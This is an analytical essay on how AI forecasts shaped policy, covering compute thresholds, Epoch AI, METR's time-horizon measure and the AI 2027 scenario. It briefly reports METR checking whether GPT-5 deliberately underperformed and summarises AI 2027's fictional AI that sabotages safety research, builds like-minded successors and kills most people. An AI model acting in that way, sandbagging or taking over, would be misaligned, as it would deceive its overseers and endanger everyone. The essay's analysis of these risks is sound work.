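American lawmakers chose a threshold ten times as high as the European one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature put the same threshold in a 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed the bill. California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act also use $10^{26}$ operations. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times as many operations as the European threshold,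 which is still well below the American one.

Clark (2024) estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that $10^{26}$ operations cost about $69 million and $10^{25}$ about $7 million, assuming that each chip costs $2 an hour, runs at 40 per cent of peak speed and uses 8-bit numbers. With the more common 16-bit format, the chips run half as fast and the cost doubles. Either way, most universities and small companies fall below the thresholds, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a main advantage in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The Institute recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, because training compute is only a rough indicator of how harmful a model may be.

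### What Epoch AI is known to have contributed

In December 2023, European legislators were still arguing about whether to regulate the developers of general-purpose models at all. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provisional agreement, traces the systemic-risk tier to guidance from the Commission and proposals from the Spanish presidency of the Council. By 7 December, journalists had seen a compromise text that included the $10^{25}$ threshold, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). TechCrunch reported in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* that the Commission had indicated it picked the figure to capture the most advanced models of the time.

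Two days after that text surfaced, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker objected that the threshold was too high. Hacker (2023) believed only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and one or two other models exceeded it. He referred readers to a study by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, so Epoch AI was not the only group supplying figures to this debate.

In its *2023 Impact Report*, Epoch AI claimed "a direct impact on government policies", but the details it gave were more modest. It had advised the British technology ministry and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, and analysed Biden's order after he issued it. It did not claim to have supplied either threshold, although an institute raising money would have had good reason to say so if it had.

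The European Commission's questions-and-answers page about the Act credits Epoch AI with the estimate that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI also advised the Joint Research Centre in 2023. The centre had supported the legislative process since 2020, so this advice could have affected the choice of $10^{25}$, but nothing in Epoch AI's own account shows that it did.

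There is better evidence of how another threshold was chosen. A model normally counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties, if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations and can generate language, images or video. The European Commission (2025) published the calculations behind this number in its guidelines. Officials estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters and got between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$. For the formula used in these estimates, they cited a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more parameters, data and computation.

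Epoch AI's part in applying the Act is easier to document. After the political agreement of December 2023, the Joint Research Centre began to study technical questions the legislators had left open, and it later recruited 15 outside experts. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the resulting study with Erben and colleagues, and the experts commented on the Commission's guidelines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on chips, has cited Epoch AI's data, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*.

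The most specific testimony came from a funder, Luke Muehlhauser, who directs grants for AI governance at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In a comment printed in Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), he called timelines a key crux for the foundation's AI grantmaking and said that the foundation had often used numbers from Epoch AI's reports in its new timelines analysis. The foundation that commissioned Cotra's model has therefore started using better inputs. Muehlhauser did not name a grant that changed as a result.

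### How many models will cross

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. In May 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast of how quickly this would happen. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. They assumed that the sizes of other developers' training runs, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as they had been since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed each threshold.

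The first model known to pass $10^{26}$ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 projection is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. These figures exclude models that developers make by further training an existing one, so a regulator who counts each variant separately will count more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028.

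Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended reviewing the European threshold twice a year and raising it from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$, because the lower threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Less than two years earlier, Hacker had called $10^{25}$ too high.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which models the law is meant to cover. In Epoch AI's median projection, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, while its estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year. Over two years, a regulator would have to raise the threshold about 21-fold to keep covering only the leading models, or cut it to about a ninth to keep covering every model above a fixed level of ability.

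A rough forecast is enough to show that a fixed threshold won't stay selective. Even in the lowest scenario, three times as many models exceed $10^{26}$ in 2030 as Erben and colleagues would want to cover. But the legislators gave the Commission power to change the threshold more than a year before Epoch AI published its projection. The projection can help the Commission decide when to change it and by how much.

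### Capability that training compute misses

Developers used to get most of a model's ability from pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. They now get a growing share from later training, which takes much less computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama's later training, on examples of good answers, took about 1 per cent as much computation as its pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used around 20 per cent of its R1 model's computation for later training, mainly to improve its reasoning, and the gain was disproportionately large. Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have expected this shift a year earlier.

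Operations in later training count towards the European threshold the same as any others, however much ability they add. In 2023, Epoch AI found that several techniques improved a trained model as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would, usually for less than 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training. Suppose a developer trains a model with $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations and then applies a technique worth a tenfold increase. The model now performs like one trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$, which would be over the threshold, but its actual total is at most $2.2 \times 10^{24}$.

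Computation that a model uses while answering does not count toward the threshold. Epoch AI found that increasing it 10- to 1,000-fold could replace a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. Developers can also leave out the compute used to train a large model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. The Commission's power to add models below the threshold is meant for such cases, but officials must first find out what a model can do, and a simple count was supposed to reduce that work.

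*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models, which would avoid much of this. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research division, made a more basic objection in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, arguing that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, accepted that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. Hooker and Aguirre can both be right, because compute predicts general ability fairly well but the link between ability and harm is much weaker. Regulators can also estimate compute before a model exists, which they can't do as well with any other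 available measure.

### Telling willing legislators whom to regulate

The public record does not show that any unwilling legislature decided to act because of Epoch AI's numbers. In Europe, the Commission and the Spanish presidency already wanted rules for the most capable models and needed a way to define those models. Using compute to define them was a prioritisation effect.

The threshold may have made some laws easier to pass. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, defended $10^{26}$ to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as a clear way to exempt models that couldn't cause critical harm. A bill also meets less opposition when it affects fewer companies. But supporters can make these arguments by counting operations, without forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive.

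Estimates of computation have to be roughly right, because if the true figure for Llama were a quarter of the estimate, the model would fall below the European threshold. Without Epoch AI, legislators could probably still have chosen much the same thresholds. The formula was public from 2020, developers know how much computation they use, and other groups were producing estimates. But governments would probably have lacked a good count of the models each threshold covers and an early warning of how fast that count would grow.

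### The costs of Epoch AI's neutrality

This information is expensive to produce. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving has granted the institute almost $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The institute also receives income from AI companies, and a contract with one of them damaged its reputation.

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote with more than 70 mathematicians. Epoch AI did not tell contributors who was paying unless they asked. OpenAI, the only AI company with access to the problems, later advertised its o3 model by claiming a score of 25 per cent on the benchmark. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla called the failure to tell contributors a mistake and acknowledged that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in its results. He promised that Epoch AI would own its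 future benchmarks, disclose their funders and offer all AI companies equal access. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, of which Epoch AI kept 20 in a private holdout set.

Disclosure does not settle whether a group that grew out of concern about AI risk should do such work. A hard, well-made benchmark shows the public how good a model is at mathematics, but it also helps developers see what to improve. Sevilla accepts that many of Epoch AI's projects may advance AI, but says the institute chooses projects for what they add to public understanding and takes no side on whether faster AI progress is good.

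Epoch AI's staff have left for projects with opposing aims. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder, left to start the safety group Apollo Research. In 2025, another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that produces data for training AI to automate work. Matthew Barnett was also a founder of Mechanize, two years after he told effective altruists that forecasting would show them which safety research could succeed. Someone who had funded Epoch AI to reduce risk could fairly complain that their money had also paid to train people who now want to speed up automation. Sevilla replied that Epoch AI is not a company incubator and that staff with different beliefs will naturally leave for different projects. This is true of any research institute, but a funder still has to count such departures as a drawback of funding Epoch AI.

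A donor to Epoch AI on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, worried that good public data could convince more people that AI is worth racing for and show companies that they are falling behind. The donor thought the effect was probably small, because the importance of AI was already widely accepted and the leading companies already knew much more than most about what was going on. Epoch AI also sells research to investment firms and holds AI stocks, so its work reaches investors directly. Forecasts written for a wide audience have probably done more to attract investors, though.

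In return, people who distrust safety campaigners listen to Epoch AI. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that "all camps" in Washington's AI policy circles trusted it. To protect this trust, Epoch AI does not lobby or make policy recommendations. It might publish how many developers a threshold would cover and point out that a government must raise the threshold to keep that number small, but it won't advise the government to raise it. Its staff may give their own opinions. The study that Sevilla co-wrote for the Joint Research Centre recommended a threshold of $10^{26}$, with a note that the authors' employers did not necessarily agree.

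## METR's time horizon

Training compute, which measures what a developer puts into a model, has become a poorer guide to what the model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, measures ability more directly. It publishes time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that AI systems complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. METR's staff left another AI safety organisation in 2023 to give the public and policymakers independent tests of leading models, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Philanthropists provide most of its funding, and AI companies supply free computing credits but no cash.

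A time horizon describes a model that already exists. To forecast the time horizons of future models, people can draw a line through the values for successive models and extend it.

### Timed experts and a fitted curve

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal and a program that can score the result. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate instead.

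The model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta(\log_2 t - \log_2 h)}}$$

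$P$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent, and $\beta$ is how sharply the chance of success falls each time the length doubles. METR also reports the length at which the chance is 80 per cent.

tdo (2025) posted METR's first measurement of GPT-5's time horizon in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. It was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 43 per cent. GPT-5 would succeed a little over a third of the time on a task of four and a half hours.

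The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be well above or below 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The values and the doubling times

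The values below come mainly from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and from METR's own publications.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 to 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
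| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to chart) | at least 16 hours |

The ranges for o3 and GPT-5 reflect changes in METR's tasks and calculations.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, with more long tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole series and 89 days for models since 2024. Other recent estimates are close to four months. In a year, the time horizon would grow 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months, eightfold if it doubled every four months, and 17-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

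The 89-day figure was a surprise. Five months earlier, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. New tasks and a few new models were enough to change the estimated doubling time.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut makes the forecast date of every later milestone about a third of a doubling time later, which is a month at the fastest rate and a little over two months at the slowest. METR calculated the 89-day figure before the correction.

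Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating those estimates as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, while a plausible systematic error could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make the slope wrong too.

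Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons rose through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so a trend that includes those years may make later progress look easier than it is.

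### Why the measure gives out at 16 hours

To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein said that when METR calls a measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

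Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours each would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded.

METR has tried a measure that avoids this problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which spending on an AI or on a human yields the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain, because it rests on two interviews and an AI model's estimates.

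On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger revision, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models' time horizons continued to grow exponentially on work that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse at assessing philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

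Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate when models have failed every time. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree and badly for tasks it can't do at all. In 2016, the abilities that people considered important in AI did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics. So models might fail at designing tests for another decade or start succeeding next year, and METR's trend for software tasks is weak evidence about which will happen.

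### Reliability and real work

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a 50 per cent success rate doesn't address. METR replies that the time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success have grown at similar rates, so it expects similar growth at higher success rates. It does not publish a 99 per cent time horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result.

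This reply is about the trend, but Marcus's complaint is partly about the level. If the curve for GPT-5 held that far out, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take about half a minute. How much this matters depends on the danger. A company that lets an AI run its servers needs it to succeed nearly every time, whereas an attacker using one can keep trying until something works. Retrying helps even the attacker less than one might expect, because GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

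The other objection is that the tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that none of them involves working with other people or AI systems, and that mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also considers METR's human testers a small and biased sample. METR accepts much of this. It found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee who doesn't know the project. Someone who knows it would be faster, so the human times are probably too long for ordinary professional work.

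The trend is again METR's best defence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. If real work follows the same pattern, the chart's dates are too early by a fixed delay, which a planner can add.

Recent evidence casts doubt on a fixed delay. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, so the delay is getting longer. The companies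 do not measure the same thing as METR, and four months is a short period for judging a trend. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for employees. The models' rapid progress may be largely confined to work that a computer can mark.

### What a month-long time horizon would decide

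Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will be able to do a month of skilled work (167 hours). That is $\log_2(167/12) \approx 3.8$ doublings from the February 2026 time horizon of 12 hours.

| Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour time horizon | Months from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | 11 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | 15 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | 27 |

Suppose that in February 2026 the planner wanted a safeguard in place before that date. A project that takes ten months, such as installing software to monitor a company's own AI agents, would be ready in time on any of the three trends. Someone starting a doctorate would not finish in time on any of them. The doubling time matters only for projects that take between 11 and 27 months, such as a two-year master's degree or a law that needs a year to pass and six months to take effect. Both of these would be finished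 in time only if the doubling time were seven months.

By the time of METR's November update, the dates were about two, six and 17 months away. The choice of trend then mattered for a different set of projects, including many ordinary research grants, and for most new hires.

The forecast date depends as much on the starting value as on the trend. With four-month doublings, the horizon reaches 167 hours in July 2026 starting from the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, and in October 2027 starting from the lower end. This 15-month spread is the same as between the fastest and slowest doubling times. A planner who wants 80 per cent reliability, and assumes the same gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons as for GPT-5, would add another ten months. Nothing special happens at 167 hours, so a safeguard that arrives three months late is still worth having. For most projects,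 a planner would do better to ask whether the work can be finished within a year or so than to choose between the trends.

### Would faster AI research follow?

A month of skilled work is a natural milestone because AI that can do it might speed up AI research itself. In 2025, METR and FRI ran a pilot survey about such an acceleration with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

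The specialists' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists gave a median of 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters 18. Such a result would therefore narrow the gap almost entirely by raising the superforecasters' estimate. AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change neither group's estimate much, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

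Tests using month-long, open-ended projects would therefore have a higher value of information than more tests like RE-Bench. The tidy software tasks used to measure the time horizon would not meet the survey's condition even if they took 167 hours.

The groups disagreed far more about what would happen to society. They gave forecasts for four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The specialists' median probabilities were all above 18 per cent, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The specialists generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the economy. Many superforecasters doubted one or both steps, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

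No measurement of time horizons will settle that disagreement, since it is about what powerful AI would do to the world. The survey is also tiny. Only one of the eight specialists had a doctorate in computer science, and on some questions participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR presents the results as suggestive only. It has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

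### Who has used the measure

METR's own planning is a clear example of forecasting showing which work matters. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) explained that it needed longer ones because models were improving so fast. A rough forecast was enough. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of roughly three hours, models would reach eight hours in four months at the fastest doubling time and ten months at the slowest, and METR needed new tasks in either case. Even without a forecast, it would have noticed the problem once models began to solve all the existing tasks.

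Developers use the measure to judge risk. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release to see whether it or models in the near future could cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how, for the evaluation, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions and an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. The results can affect which safeguards a company needs, so this use is also a form of prioritisation. But a finished model's time horizon is measured, and the doubling time is used only to forecast the models that follow.

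Forecasters use the trend to revise their timelines, and the AI Futures Project considers METR's tasks the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and when GPT-5 fell well short he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Cotra, who now works at METR, revised in the other direction. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below 15. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

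These revisions changed priorities only if someone then chose different work. Multiplier used Greenblatt's estimates to compare a policy job with a master's degree, and its comparison suggests that changing such a choice can require a large revision.

The best-documented effect of METR's time horizon chart is on public attention. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, described the chart as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments. When METR published its result for Opus 4.6, the mood went from "feverish to panicked", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). The upper end of that result's confidence interval was 12 times the lower end, so the reaction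 can't have depended much on the result's accuracy.

Such attention can increase support for safety work, but it also reaches people who want faster progress. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest time horizon and that Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively. Companies would have spent heavily on chips even without METR, because customers were already paying for AI that could write software. METR contributed a unit that people outside the field could understand, and investors can use it as easily as legislators can.

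## AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

METR's famous chart came out of its work measuring AI systems, but *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* were written for a wide public from the start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, in June 2024. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both forecasts described AI taking over AI research by about 2027, and both reached people who don't read technical reports. If forecasts persuade people in power to act on AI risk, we should see that effect with these two.

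### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. According to Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), OpenBrain's systems get good at programming, and by early 2026 AI software progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. A year later the systems have almost automated programming, and China steals the leading model, which makes the race between the two countries closer. AI then improves itself so quickly that by the end of 2027 it is far better than the best people at every mental task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the system is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks a memo about it to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

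If the committee decides to race, the AI builds successors that share its goals. It comes to run the economy through robots and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If the committee decides to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and gains a few months for testing, which turns out to be enough. The writers thought the race ending more likely. They included the slowdown ending partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate how sure they were of disaster. Lifland thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

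The good ending of AI 2027 depends on luck, since nobody can be confident in new safeguards after a few months. The team tried for a while to write a version in which people had much more time, but couldn't find a believable way for governments to arrange it. Lifland thought this was valuable to know. Such a finding can change what somebody works on, and it doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving in 2027.

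### The models under the story

The timelines supplement estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One method extends the trend in METR's time horizon. The other, which the team relied on more, starts from benchmark scores and adds time for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing real work.

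The first method allows each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before, which has a large effect on the date. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less. An endless series of doublings then takes

$$6 + 6(0.9) + 6(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{6}{1-0.9} = 60 \text{ months}$$

If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite within five years, however short it is at the start. Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit and LessWrong, complained that on this assumption even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI in a few years. AI Futures Project admitted that its implementation was quick and dirty, but replied that the assumption was meant for recent AI systems, not for any starting point. Johnson's objection still matters for recent systems. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time instead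 of 10, the horizon takes ten years to become infinite instead of five, and measurements of a handful of models can hardly distinguish the two rates.

The blogger titotal published a longer critique of the timelines models. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes and rejected most of the other criticisms.

The team modelled takeoff separately. They estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at human speed, and that AI researchers, working up to 250 times as fast, would do it in roughly one year. Steve Newman, another critic, called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If some fraction of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can speed up by at most one divided by that fraction. A 250-fold gain is therefore impossible if even 0.5 per cent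 of AI research can't be sped up. Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best human researchers at everything leaves no task for humans to slow down, so the objection has to be about the computing power that experiments need. He thought that better judgment about which experiments to run might make the same computers over 100 times as useful, but acknowledged that this was an aggressive extrapolation.

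### Who read it

AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks and that 166,000 watched one podcast interview. Team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also believes, though he gave no number, that many people are now entering AI safety because of the scenario, which would be a persuasion effect.

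The most powerful known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. He said in 2025 that he had read it and was worried, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report that draws on the Washington Post. In an interview that May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause if America did.

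*AI 2027*, whose writers fear a race, reached the vice president, and he responded with the main argument for racing. He probably didn't learn that argument from the scenario, because in February 2025, two months before it came out, he had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Vance's reading of AI 2027 and his worry are documented, but neither the writers nor their critics name a law, order or budget that changed as a result. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked which people with the power to act pay attention to it. Another reader replied on the project's behalf that the writers had talked to members of Congress, but gave no example of a result.

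Gary Marcus made a much larger claim in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that America had built its "entire national policy" on AI around the false idea that AGI was imminent. He blamed popular podcasts that promoted *AI 2027* and, he said, refused to let him rebut it. His evidence is that talking points from the scenario resemble those heard in Washington. The resemblance may be real, but AI companies had been telling officials similar things for years, so it doesn't show that officials got their talking points from the scenario.

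### Research or presentation

Jason Green-Lowe argued in a series of posts that AI governance groups should spend more of their money on advocacy and less on research. One reader offered *AI 2027* as a counterexample, writing that research took up most of the work on the scenario and was instrumental to its success. The reader added that good research wins over experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who has more influence than a large number of campaigners.

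Green-Lowe replied that the main text of *AI 2027* is itself advocacy. Readers click a green or red button to choose a good or bad ending, which encourages them to want the White House to take control of computing power and bring in outside oversight. The research is on secondary pages for readers who want more. Green-Lowe wished more researchers would arrange their work this way. He also thought that the first famous scientist to back a policy greatly improves its chances, while the tenth mostly just adds to the count in a survey.

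Lifland's account of how the team worked supports Green-Lowe's view about reach. The blogger Scott Alexander spent much less time on the project than anyone else, but he rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks he probably contributed a great deal to its success. Numerical supplements alone would hardly have drawn a million visitors.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the research helps answer questions from people who have read the story. A congressional staffer, for example, may ask why programmers can't simply write the right goals into an AI, and a lobbyist who hasn't studied the subject will struggle to answer. The same participant warned against overrating Vance's interest, since people can read a document without changing their priorities. They wanted the team to spend its time meeting the hundred to a thousand people who matter most and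 learning what each could accept. If this is right, presentation brought in the readers, but turning their interest into policy takes both research and many meetings.

### Grades and moving dates

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story's version of 2025 with the real year.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
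| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's head start on its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team averaged across categories of prediction and judged that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent, but seven of them are about computing power, which the team didn't want to count so heavily. The grade also depends on how one treats an error in a published graph. METR's time horizon grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace implied by the model behind it. Reasonable graders could therefore put the scenario anywhere from well behind schedule to nearly on time.

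At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the takeoff that takes up 2027 in the story would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the team expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, its adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

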